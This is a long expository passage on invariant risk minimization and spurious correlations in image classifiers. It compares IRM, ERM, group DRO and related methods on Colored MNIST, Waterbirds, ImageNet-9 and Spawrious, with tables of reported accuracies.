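| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |

IRMv1's training accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher, six points below that of a network given no colour information. ERM's training accuracy was above 85%, the most that a classifier using both colour and digit could be expected to reach on new data from the same two environments, so the network had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels.

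The comparison was slightly uneven because, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the settings for ERM were arbitrary, whereas those for IRMv1 came from a random search that took test accuracy into account. They reran both methods with random settings and a squared loss, and IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ERM. But when they used only the training environments to choose among the IRMv1 networks, the chosen network did worse on the test than a model that always outputs zero. IRMv1 can therefore learn to use the digit, but the training data do not show which settings will make it do so.

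### When the animal settles the label

Colour helps predict the label because some labels are flipped. The label of a high digit has a 75% probability of being 1 if only the digit is known. Colour depends on the final label, so it gives evidence about whether the label was flipped. The table gives the probability that the label of a high digit is 1.

| What the observer sees | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
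|---|---|---|---|
| The digit, without its colour | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| The digit in red | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| The digit in green | 43% | 25% | 96% |

A clear picture of a cow is labelled "cow" on both grass and sand, so no second table of this kind is possible. Ahuja and colleagues defined two kinds of invariant feature to capture this contrast. An invariant feature is *fully informative* if, in every environment, the rest of the input adds no information about the label once the feature is known (Y is independent of X given Φ(X)). It is *partially informative* if the rest of the input adds information in at least one environment. The digit in Colored MNIST is partially informative, while the animal in the ten-number dataset is fully informative. According to Ahuja and colleagues, invariant features are also fully informative in most data labelled by people, with blurred objects as a rare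 exception.

By a rough calculation, the IRMv1 penalty changes which rule is best on the coloured digits but not on cows and camels. On the coloured digits, a rule that uses only colour, with its scores scaled as well as possible, has a total cross-entropy of about 0.85 over the two training environments. A rule that uses only the digit has 1.12, so the colour rule is better under ERM. The colour rule's penalty is only 0.015, but a λ above about 19 makes the digit rule better. In the ten-number cows-and-camels dataset, the background-only rule has a total cross-entropy of 0.40 over the three environments and a penalty of about 0.01. The animal rule can bring both arbitrarily close to zero with large enough weights, so it is already better at λ = 0. The difficulty there is reaching that rule in training.

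Arjovsky and colleagues come close to conceding this in their closing dialogue, where Eric says that empirical risk minimization (ERM) is especially useful in the "realizable case", when some available rule has zero error. The best invariant rule then has zero error in every environment, so looking for a rule with no training errors is a sensible way to find it. The cows and camels on the paper's first page are such a case if people can label the photographs without mistakes.

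Ahuja and colleagues tested a version without flipped labels, in which the label is the digit itself. Each of the ten digits has its own colour. In the first training environment, all images of a digit have its colour. In the second, 90% do, and the rest have a random colour. In the test, all the colours are random. The table compares the accuracies on this version, in per cent, with those from the same paper's run on the original task.

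| Method | Flipped labels, two classes | True labels, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 16.8 | 60.3 |
| IRMv1 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Training on colours unrelated to the label | 70.4 | 99.0 |

IRMv1's lead over ERM falls from 50 points to one. The two versions also differ in the number of classes and in how the test treats colour, so the rise in ERM's accuracy from 17% to 60% is weak evidence about the effect of label noise. Comparing the methods within each column is fairer because both had the same data. On the true labels, IRMv1 closed almost none of the 39-point gap between ERM and training on unrelated colours.

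### Two inputs and no mistakes

An even smaller problem from Ahuja and colleagues shows what the constraint does not exclude. It has one animal input, 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and one background input, 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The two inputs match more than 50% of the time in every environment, but the rate varies. A classifier could give the animal a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0.9, and answer "cow" if the sum is at least 0.95.

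| Picture | Animal input | Background input | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | "cow", right |
| Cow on sand | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | "cow", right |
| Camel on grass | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | "camel", right |
| Camel on sand | 0 | 0 | 0 | "camel", right |
| Camel on ground greener than any in training | 0 | 3 | 2.7 | "cow", wrong |

The classifier relies on the background nearly as much as on the animal, yet it makes no errors on the four combinations that occur in training. No classifier can do better in any environment, so this one meets IRM's constraint under 0-1 loss, which counts errors. The same is true of every classifier of this form whose animal weight is larger in absolute value than its background weight and whose threshold is half the sum of the two weights. Only a classifier with a background weight of zero stays correct for every background value, and the constraint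 does not require that weight to be zero.

Under 0-1 loss, the constraint is so easy to meet that even the type of ground alone meets it, because "cow" is the best answer for grass at any match rate above 50%. But the problem remains with a loss based on probabilities. Each of the four sums in training belongs to pictures with a single label, so the share of cows at each sum is the same in every environment, either 0% or 100%, as the original invariance condition requires. IRMv1's penalty hardly helps either. If each sum is measured from the threshold and multiplied by 200, the penalty, which is the squared slope of the cross-entropy, is less than one billionth at a match rate of 95%.

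Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) proved a general version of this last point in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. If the errors over all training environments add up to at most δ, the squared slope in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L is an upper bound on how fast the slope can change. Any model that fits its training data closely enough therefore has a small penalty, whatever features it uses. Large networks can usually fit their training data very closely.

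Adding environments does not help with the two-input problem. A new country with a match rate of 60% or 99% contains the same four combinations, and the classifier gets them right there too. Ahuja and colleagues note that even infinitely many such environments would rule out none of the classifiers. In linear regression, by contrast, each new environment can exclude further rules, and with more than about twice as many environments as inputs, IRM is certain to find the invariant rule under mild conditions.

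As with the ten-number dataset, a model can score perfectly on reversed backgrounds and still use the background. This classifier labels every cow on sand and every camel on grass correctly, and only the greener field in the last row shows that its background weight is not zero.

Unfamiliar animals are a harder problem than unfamiliar backgrounds. If the training animals have inputs of 0 and 1, a classifier that ignores the background can fit them perfectly with any threshold in between. A new animal with an input of 0.4 is a cow if the true threshold is 0.3 and a camel if it is 0.5, and both thresholds fit the training data equally well. Ahuja and colleagues proved that in linear classification, if there is a gap between the training cows and the training camels and all the training animals stay within a bounded range, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error on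 animals outside that range. This is a worst-case result, so a classifier may still do well on most new breeds of cow. But a guarantee for cows and camels has to assume that the test animals resemble those in training, however many environments the training set covers.

### Penalising unnecessary information

To remove the background weight, Ahuja and colleagues added the *information bottleneck*, which favours features that retain as little of the input as possible while still predicting the label. The amount retained is the entropy of the features, the average number of bits needed to record them. In the two-input problem at a match rate of 95%, the animal and the background each have an entropy of 1 bit, and the two together have 1.29 bits. A classifier needs the animal to avoid errors, so the bottleneck favours using the animal alone, which has lower entropy than both together.

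Entropy is awkward to minimise, so the practical method penalises the variance of the model's output instead. This also works against mixed rules. The classifier with weights of 1 and 0.9 scores matched pictures 0.95 above or below the threshold and mismatched ones only 0.05 above or below, with a variance of about 0.86. A rule that uses only the animal can keep the same minimum distance from the threshold by scoring every picture 0.05 above or below it, which reduces the variance to 0.0025.

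Ahuja and colleagues added the penalty to ERM, giving IB-ERM, and to IRMv1, giving IB-IRM. They used the original test protocol. The table shows error rates in per cent on the ten-number dataset (Example 2 in the original tests) and its scrambled version (Example 2s).

| Method | Example 2, three environments | Example 2s, three environments | Example 2, six environments | Example 2s, six environments |
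|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 42 | 45 | 37 | 46 |
| IRMv1 | 45 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| IB-ERM | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| IB-IRM | 0 | 6 | 43 | 45 |

IB-ERM nearly solves both versions without comparing environments. The invariance penalty does not help here, and with six environments, adding it to the bottleneck raises the error back to that of the background-only rule. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when it is unknown whether the invariant feature is fully informative, because in their theory it is the only one of the four methods that succeeds in both cases. Their results on cows and camels do not support that choice unless someone finds a better way to set the two penalties.

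Part of the benefit probably comes from speed. For the two-input problem, Ahuja and colleagues proved that the variance penalty makes the background's share of the weights fall much faster during training. In their example, with a match rate of 90%, when IB-ERM has reduced the background weight to a thousandth of the animal weight, the background weight under ERM is still at least 9% of the animal weight. Nagarajan and colleagues attributed this slow decline under ERM to statistical skew.

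The improvement was smaller on images. On the ten-class coloured digits, IB-ERM reached 71.8% accuracy, against 60.3% for ERM and 99.0% for training on images whose colours were unrelated to the digits, closing less than a third of the gap between those two. On camera-trap photographs from one unseen location, IB-ERM reached 56.4%, against 49.8% for ERM, but ERM's result varied by more than four points over only three repeats.

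The bottleneck can also select for the wrong feature. Suppose the label depends, with some noise, on whether two animal features differ, and the background agrees with the label more often than this rule does. The two animal features together take more bits to record than the background, so minimising entropy favours the background. Ahuja and colleagues use a case like this to argue that invariance is still necessary when the animal features are only partially informative about the label. On the original Colored MNIST, IB-ERM had 50.2% accuracy, no better than guessing, while IB-IRM reached 67.7%.

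### Too many backgrounds for the environments

Colored MNIST has one spurious feature, colour, and two training environments, whereas photographs vary in many background features at once. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out how many environments IRM needs with many such features. They used a model that should suit IRM, in which the label shifts the average of several invariant features by the same amount in every environment, and shifts the average of several environmental features by an amount that depends on the environment. All the features are noisy, so the invariant ones only partly predict the label.

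"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" reports a sharp threshold for linear models. If there are more environments than environmental features, the best IRM solution uses only the invariant features, apart from some degenerate cases. Otherwise, the best solution also uses environmental features.

A classifier can satisfy the invariance constraint and still use the background. Suppose two background features, greenness and brightness, are equally noisy everywhere. In the first country, cow pictures have an average greenness of 1 and an average brightness of 2, and in the second the two values are swapped. The averages for camel pictures are the negatives of these. Each feature's link to the label changes between countries, but the sum of the two features averages 3 for cows in both. A classifier that uses the sum has the same best weight in both countries, so the sum counts as invariant.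 Using the sum also lowers the training error, so a model that includes it scores better on IRM's objective. In a third country where both averages were 1, the sum would average only 2 for cows, so it would no longer count as invariant, and neither would any other combination of the two features.

Nobody knows how many background features a photograph has in this sense, but there are surely more than the handful of countries or cameras in a typical dataset. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that when there are too few environments and the background features predict the label well enough, a model that uses only the background can meet the constraint and have a lower training error than the best invariant model.

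Their result for nonlinear models is more pessimistic. They construct a model that behaves like the ideal invariant classifier on inputs close to the training environments and like ERM everywhere else. Its penalty is tiny because almost no training examples fall in the region where it behaves like ERM. In an environment far enough from the training ones, nearly all examples fall in that region, and if the correlation between background and label is reversed there, the model can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The proof shows that such a model can have a low IRMv1 loss, but not that gradient descent would find it. IRMv1's test accuracy on the coloured digits suggests that training sometimes finds a much better model.

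Wang and colleagues answered the linear result with *invariant-feature subspace recovery*, which does not use IRM's objective. It looks for the directions in which the inputs of one class differ between environments. One version, ISR-Mean, averages the cow inputs in each environment. Under the assumptions of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the animal part of this average is the same everywhere, so any difference between the averages lies in a background direction. ISR-Mean finds those directions with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, removes them from the data, and trains an ordinary classifier on what is left.

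ISR-Mean also needs one more environment than there are background features, so it would need six for the five background features in Example 2. A second version, ISR-Cov, instead compares how the cow inputs vary around their average. It needs only two environments, provided the amount of background variation differs between them. Both versions avoid IRM's difficult optimisation, which may end in a poor solution even when the best one is right.

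ISR's success on Example 2 is partly due to the dataset, which is easier than the general theory suggests. Changing the match rate shifts the averages of all five background numbers together, so the average cow moves along a single direction, and removing that direction removes nearly all the information about grass and sand. The user must also tell ISR how many background directions to remove. For photographs, Wang and colleagues applied ISR to the features of an already trained network and used labels for the type of background as the environments, but a user who has those labels already knows what the shortcut is.

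### A penalty that permits too much

Rosenfeld and colleagues left open the possibility that IRM works as intended when the spurious feature is simple and the environments are sufficient. Kamath and colleagues tested this by reducing Colored MNIST to two inputs, one for the type of digit and one for the colour. With the original probabilities, IRMv1 gives the same rule as the full method in the limit of very large λ, and that rule uses only the digit. They then changed the probabilities so that the digit disagrees with the label in 10% of cases. Colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The table gives squared losses.

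| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 relies on colour more than ERM does, even though the digit predicts the label better than colour in both training environments. This reliance increases with λ, although the penalty is meant to reduce it. In this example, all three trained rules give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence, so their accuracies would not reveal the failure.

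The slope is zero when multiplying all the scores by a common factor would not reduce the loss. A rule can pass this check with errors that cancel, such as a score that is too high for a high digit in red and too low for a high digit in green in the same environment. The full constraint excludes such rules because it allows a separate correction for each combination of inputs. In the two-input problem, the full constraint leaves only the digit rule and the rule that always outputs zero. The slope condition leaves at least two more, one of which has the lowest training loss of all. Léon Bottou, one of IRM's four creators, supplied this analysis to Kamath and colleagues.

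Adding any number of environments of the same kind does not remove the extra rules, and IRMv1 still chooses the same one as long as colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of cases in each environment. Kamath and colleagues also changed the probabilities in three environments by at most half a percentage point, as sampling error in a small sample might. The only rule that then passed the slope condition exactly was the one that always outputs zero. A moderate λ avoids this, but there is no established way to choose λ without test data.

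With real networks and the altered digits, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, so the failure was milder than in the exact calculation. The failure was clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately, a setup closer to the two-input problem.

Later variants mostly try to improve the penalty. Yoshida and Slavakis argue that training environments are often too similar for the penalty to work. They compute the squared slope for each example before averaging, and then exaggerate the differences between environments. Their mm-IRMv1 gives extra weight to the environment with the largest penalty and can give the others negative weight, as if training included a more extreme environment. v-IRMv1 adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

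They tested both with ResNet-18 on two datasets with artificial colours and on PACS and VLCS, which combine images from several sources. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Coloured clothing images | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9 | 28.4 | 76.7 | 57.7 |
| IRMv1 | 64.7 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 58.4 |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 58.4 |
| mm-IRMv1 | 66.8 | 73.5 | 72.7 | 59.0 |

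On average, v-IRMv1 is 21 points more accurate than ERM, but the entire lead comes from the two coloured datasets. On PACS, ERM is slightly more accurate than the other three methods, and on VLCS the differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, had already found that well-tuned ERM was hard to beat on standard tests of this kind.

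The new penalties do not solve the two-input problem either. If a classifier makes no mistakes in training and its scores are large, the slope is close to zero for every example. The average, maximum and variance across environments are then also close to zero, and the classifier with a background weight of 0.9 still passes.

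## Versions with real and generated images

Most of the evidence against invariance training comes from lists of numbers and images of coloured digits, where researchers can set exactly how often a background appears with a label. In ordinary photographs, that frequency depends on where animals live and where photographers go. To control it, researchers paste animals onto new backgrounds, swap the backgrounds of existing photographs, or generate pictures from text. These methods also change other things in the picture, and any of those changes can lower a classifier's score.

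### Birds pasted onto land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, the best known of these tests, for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from CUB, a collection covering 200 bird species, cut out each bird along the outline supplied with the collection, and pasted it onto a picture of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". In the training set, 95% of each class is on its usual background. In the test set, half of each class is on water and half on land, so that the combinations that are rare in training have enough pictures for a reliable score.

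A classifier can fail on these rare combinations and still have high average accuracy. The table shows how two hypothetical rules would score on the mix of pictures in the training set. The background-only rule labels every bird on water a waterbird and every bird on land a landbird. The other rule labels every bird correctly except waterbirds on land, which it always labels landbirds.

| Group | Pictures | Share | Background-only rule | Rule that misses only waterbirds on land |
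|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all pictures | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Worst group | | | 0% | 0% |

The background-only rule gets every mismatched picture wrong but still has an average accuracy of 95%. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure but cannot distinguish between the two rules, so it is best to report the accuracy of all four groups.

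"Average accuracy" on Waterbirds also has two meanings. The background-only rule scores 50% on a plain average over the test set, because half of the test pictures are mismatched. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, which gives the rule 95% again. Some later papers use the plain average, so their figures are not comparable with the original ones.

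### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) with *group distributionally robust optimization* (group DRO), which minimises the highest group loss instead of the average loss. During training, group DRO gives each group a weight and raises it when that group's loss is high. This requires a group label for every training picture, but not for the test pictures. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table gives test accuracies in per cent, with averages weighted by each group's share of the training data.

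| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training, usual settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Best settings from a wider search | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

After one pass through the training data, the ERM network behaved almost like the background-only rule, as expected if networks learn the background first. After full training, it classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60% of the test pictures in its worst group. It had apparently memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning to recognise the birds on any background.

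The strong penalty greatly lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy. Nagarajan and colleagues had recommended such a penalty against statistical skew, but this one was 10,000 times the usual strength, and the network could no longer fit the exceptions even in training. The same penalty helped group DRO. Without it, the network fits every training picture, so the loss is close to zero in all four groups and the group weights have little to correct.

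Accuracy also drops more from training to test for small groups. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of pictures in the group and C is a constant chosen by search. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Simply drawing training pictures from all four groups equally often reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy in the wider search, so most of the gain over ERM does not require group DRO.

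### What else lowers the Waterbirds score

Scenery is only one reason for the low worst-group accuracy. Landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one in training, which favours the answer "landbird" when a picture is unclear, whatever the background. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Idrissi and colleagues in which balancing the classes removed most of the difficulty. The training set also has only 56 waterbirds on land, which is very few to learn from. Even under group DRO with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in the test than in training, compared with 1.0 point lower in the largest group.

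The choice of pictures within each group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026), a paper on selecting small training sets, compared selections from Waterbirds with identical group sizes, and therefore the same match rate. Worst-group accuracy was 52.2% when the selection favoured difficult pictures and 64.0% when it favoured easy ones.

Comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water measures the background's effect better than the worst-group score alone, because the shortage of waterbirds affects both groups and both consist of cut-out birds. The comparison is imperfect because a white gull may be easier to see against a dark forest than against the sea. A carelessly cut gull may also keep a thin rim of its original water, which would help a network classify the gull correctly on land without recognising the bird itself.

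Some of the labels may be wrong too. A table of CUB species in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks the Eastern Towhee, Western Meadowlark and Western Wood Pewee as water birds, although all three live on land. It marks the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. A likely explanation is that the species names were searched for "tern", which is on Sagawa and colleagues' list of seabirds and also occurs in "Eastern" and "Western".

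If the Waterbirds labels contain the same mistake, it affects about 72 of the 1,113 training waterbirds, because CUB contributes about 24 training pictures for each of the three species. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would then lose six or seven points of accuracy on waterbirds. It would call a towhee in a forest a landbird, which would count as an error on a waterbird on land, the kind people usually blame on the background. A trained network could avoid this loss by learning to label the three species as waterbirds, if the test labels contain the same mistake.

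Other cases are ambiguous rather than wrong, such as the Red-winged Blackbird, which counts as a land bird but often nests in marshes. *Automated dataset generation for image recognition using the example of taxonomy* (2018) adds that lay workers, not biologists, filtered the CUB photographs, so some species labels may be incorrect. Most such errors should have little effect here, because confusing one gull species with another doesn't change the bird's label as a waterbird.

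The networks' earlier training on ImageNet can instead make a score look better than Waterbirds training alone would justify. ImageNet contains dozens of bird classes, so a network trained on it can already distinguish many birds. Some photographs may also be in both ImageNet and CUB, because CUB's photographs come from Flickr, as do many of ImageNet's.

### Waterbirds scores in 2026

In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) tested several methods with and without the 240 mismatched training pictures. Their method, AutoBackSwap, separates birds from backgrounds, fills the holes the birds leave, and recombines birds and backgrounds at random for training. A second network finds the birds, after training on 287 pictures in which people had marked the patches showing a bird. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent.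 The last three models were not trained on Waterbirds.

| Method | With mismatched pictures | Without mismatched pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| AutoBackSwap | over 92 | about 92 |
| CLIP | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| SAM3 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, told to ignore the background | 70.6 | 70.6 |

The mismatched pictures are 5% of the training set, but removing them lowered ERM's score by more than 40 points. Training details also matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues had measured 7.0% for ERM on a similar set without mismatches, compared with 33.4% here. Group DRO's 82.2% is also well below the original 91.4%, probably in part because Sagawa and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy, while Roder and Schweighofer used average accuracy. Both teams used validation pictures with equal numbers on each background, which someone with only the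 skewed training data would not have.

AutoBackSwap's result is impressive, but the method makes its training pictures in much the same way as Sagawa and colleagues made the test pictures, so it prepares a network for cut-out birds as well as for unfamiliar backgrounds. The method in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also kept worst-group accuracy above 90% at a match rate of 100%.

With scores this high, Waterbirds no longer separates the best methods well. *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (2023) criticises it as too simple because it has only two classes with two groups each and a spurious feature that networks learn very early. The three models that did not train on Waterbirds show that the test can still be hard. Their errors cannot come from the 95% match rate in Waterbirds, but they may come from links in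 the models' earlier training data, the wording of the classes, or the doubtful labels.

### Exchanging the backgrounds of photographs

Waterbirds deliberately links birds to backgrounds. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9 to measure links between objects and backgrounds already present in ImageNet. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures. From these, Xiao and colleagues made seven altered versions by removing the object, removing the background, or combining the object with the background of another picture.

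Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40 to 50% of test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. But cutting out only the object leaves a hole in its shape, which also reveals something about the object. In one version, Xiao and colleagues therefore removed the whole rectangle around the object and filled it with repeated copies of a strip of the background. They avoided programs that fill holes with plausible content, since such a program might learn to fill a hole above a flower with an insect. They also removed test pictures by hand if part of the object, or a second one, was still visible.

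To measure how much a network relies on the background when the object is visible, Xiao and colleagues placed each object on the background of another picture, from either the same class or a random class. Both versions contain cut-out objects on unfamiliar backgrounds, but only the same-class backgrounds carry information about the right answer. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is the *background gap*. The table gives accuracies in per cent for two ResNet-50 networks.

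| Test pictures | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained only on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from the same class | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background gap | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Background alone, with repeated strips | 17.8 | 43.6 |

Both networks lose about 20 points between the original pictures and the random backgrounds. The network trained on all of ImageNet loses 13.9 of these points even in the same-class version, where the new background comes from the right class. Cut edges, damaged outlines and unnatural combinations probably explain much of that loss. The network trained only on the nine classes loses most of the 20 points when the background stops matching the class. Without the same-class version, the two networks would therefore seem to rely on the background equally.

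The background gap is the best evidence in these image tests that the background itself misleads a network. The gap may underestimate this effect, because a background from the same class does not always suit the object. For example, a robin placed on the ocean from a seagull picture counts as a bird on a bird background. Across all the networks, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues found that neither finer classes nor more training pictures explained much of this difference.

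Two other well-known figures from the same paper need more caution. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network predict that background's class. This is the worst case from a search over many backgrounds, and a typical background is much less harmful. The paper also reports that networks need the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. This figure counts pictures that a network classified correctly in the original but not with a random background, so damage from cutting and pasting also contributes to it.

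Training on objects with random backgrounds can reduce a network's reliance on backgrounds. A network trained this way was 17.3 points more accurate on pictures with random backgrounds than one trained on the original pictures. It was only about 15% accurate when shown backgrounds alone. It was somewhat less accurate than the other network on the original pictures, which would be expected if some of the discarded information was useful.

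### More accurate networks and their backgrounds

More accurate networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but lost less accuracy when the background was wrong. The least accurate of the ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues compared (67.9% on ImageNet) had a background gap of 13.6 points and classified 15.7% of the backgrounds correctly. The most accurate (80.0%) had a gap of 7.8 points and classified 20.6% of the backgrounds correctly. The paper's abstract mentions that better models tend to depend on backgrounds less, but not that they are better at using a background alone.

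*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern among 32 networks. When a white patch covered the object, the smallest ResNet still chose the correct class out of 1,000 for 0.9% of images, and a much larger network did so for 5.9%. The larger networks also lost less accuracy when white or a texture replaced the background.

These two trends are compatible because a background is most useful when the object is unclear, as with the blurred animal on grass. A better network may extract more information from the background but rely on it less when the object is clear. Part of the improvement on masked pictures could also come from objects that the masks fail to cover. Sehwag and colleagues mention pictures of ants in which the marked boxes miss some of the ants, and a better network may be better at spotting these.

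ImageNet also has labelling errors, which affect 12.3% of its wildlife pictures according to *Bugs in the Data* (2022). Many of these errors matter less in ImageNet-9 because its classes are broad, so a fox labelled as the wrong kind of fox is still a carnivore. The errors also affect both of the accuracies compared in the background gap, because the same objects appear on both kinds of background.

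### Smaller objects

Changing the background lowers accuracy more when the object is small. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested this in *Corner Cases* with Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, which varies the background, size and position of an object separately. They cut out the rectangle around each object, resized it and placed it in the centre or top right corner of a picture 224 pixels wide. The background was either the object's own, with the hole filled in by a program, or one from another picture. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50, which scored 80.2% on unaltered pictures.

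| Width of the object's square | Centre, own background | Centre, random background | Corner, own background | Corner, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 72.4 | 55.9 | 70.2 | 55.6 |
| 84 pixels | 62.2 | 23.4 | 56.8 | 24.2 |
| 56 pixels | 45.8 | 11.8 | 36.7 | 6.8 |

Halving the width of a centred object lowers the score by about 27 points even on its own background, so a small object can produce a low score without a misleading background. Changing the background lowers the score by 17 points for the largest objects and 34 for the smallest. Position matters less, though small objects are harder to recognise in a corner. A benchmark will therefore exaggerate the effect of the background if its mismatched pictures happen to show smaller animals. Assigning backgrounds at random should prevent this in a large set, but perhaps not in a group of 56.

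This test has its own artefacts. The rectangles include some of the original scenery, and the program that fills the holes may leave clues about the missing object. Any object that ImageNet's boxes missed also remains in the background. When Fatima and colleagues cut along the object's outline instead, accuracy for large centred objects on random backgrounds fell from 55.9% to 31.3%. They attribute the drop to inaccurate outlines, particularly for small and thin objects such as insects. Losing the original scenery inside the rectangle may also have contributed.

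A network trained equally often on all the combinations had much less of this problem. For the smallest centred objects, it scored 62.3% on their own backgrounds and 54.6% on random ones, a difference of about 8 points, compared with 34 for the original network. This suggests that small objects contain enough information and that the original network had not learned to use it.

### Generated dogs

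Generating the whole picture avoids the cut edges left by pasting an animal onto a new background. Lynch and colleagues built Spawrious, a set of about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds in six places, using Stable Diffusion, a program that produces pictures from text. They also varied the dog's fur, its pose and the time of day in the text. A second program wrote a caption for each picture, and they kept only pictures whose captions contained keywords such as "dog".

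In the *one-to-one* versions, each breed has its own usual place. The table shows the hard version.

| Breed | Usual place in training | Place in the test | Breed usually in that place during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | Jungle | Mountain | Dachshund |
| Dachshund | Mountain | Snow | Labrador |
| Labrador | Snow | Desert | Corgi |
| Corgi | Desert | Jungle | Bulldog |

In the two training environments, 97% and 87% of the dogs are in their usual place, and the rest are on a beach. A background-only rule that guesses among the four breeds for beach pictures would score about 94% in training and 0% in the test. Unlike Waterbirds, this training set has no pictures in which the place suggests the wrong breed, so only the beach pictures require a network to use the dog itself.

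In the *many-to-many* versions, each pair of breeds shares a pair of places. In the hard version, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on beaches and in snow during training, while labradors and corgis appear on mountains and in deserts. The test swaps the two pairs of places. A classifier could use the place to choose the pair of breeds and the dog's appearance to choose within the pair. It would then label every training picture correctly and every test picture incorrectly. Nothing in the training pictures rules out this shortcut, just as nothing rules out relying on grass when cows always stand on it.

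The table gives test accuracies in per cent for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Besides ERM and invariant risk minimization (IRM), it includes CORAL, which penalises differences between environments in the average and spread of the network's features.

| Version | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5 | 75.5 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6 | 76.4 | 81.1 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3 | 74.9 | 79.7 |
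| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1 | 67.8 | 65.2 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7 | 60.9 | 68.0 |
| Average | 70.2 | 71.9 | 77.5 |

All methods scored 98 to 99% on new pictures from the training environments, so accuracy fell sharply in the test. Yet even ERM scored well above the 0% that a rule using only the background would score, so it relied considerably on the dogs. IRM was slightly better than ERM on average with this network but worse with the smaller ResNet-18. No method reached 70% on the hard many-to-many version.

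Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations for each difficulty level by how badly ERM did on them, and they have no theoretical explanation for why some are harder. The levels are not a reliable ranking, since ERM does worse in the table on the medium many-to-many version than on the hard one. The scores are hard to compare with those on Waterbirds, because Lynch and colleagues chose their settings using only data like the training data.

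In the hard one-to-one version, ERM's most frequent mistake was classifying dachshunds as labradors. The test dachshunds stand in snow, as the training labradors did. This is the best evidence that the background causes the errors, because poor pictures of dachshunds alone would not obviously produce this mistake.

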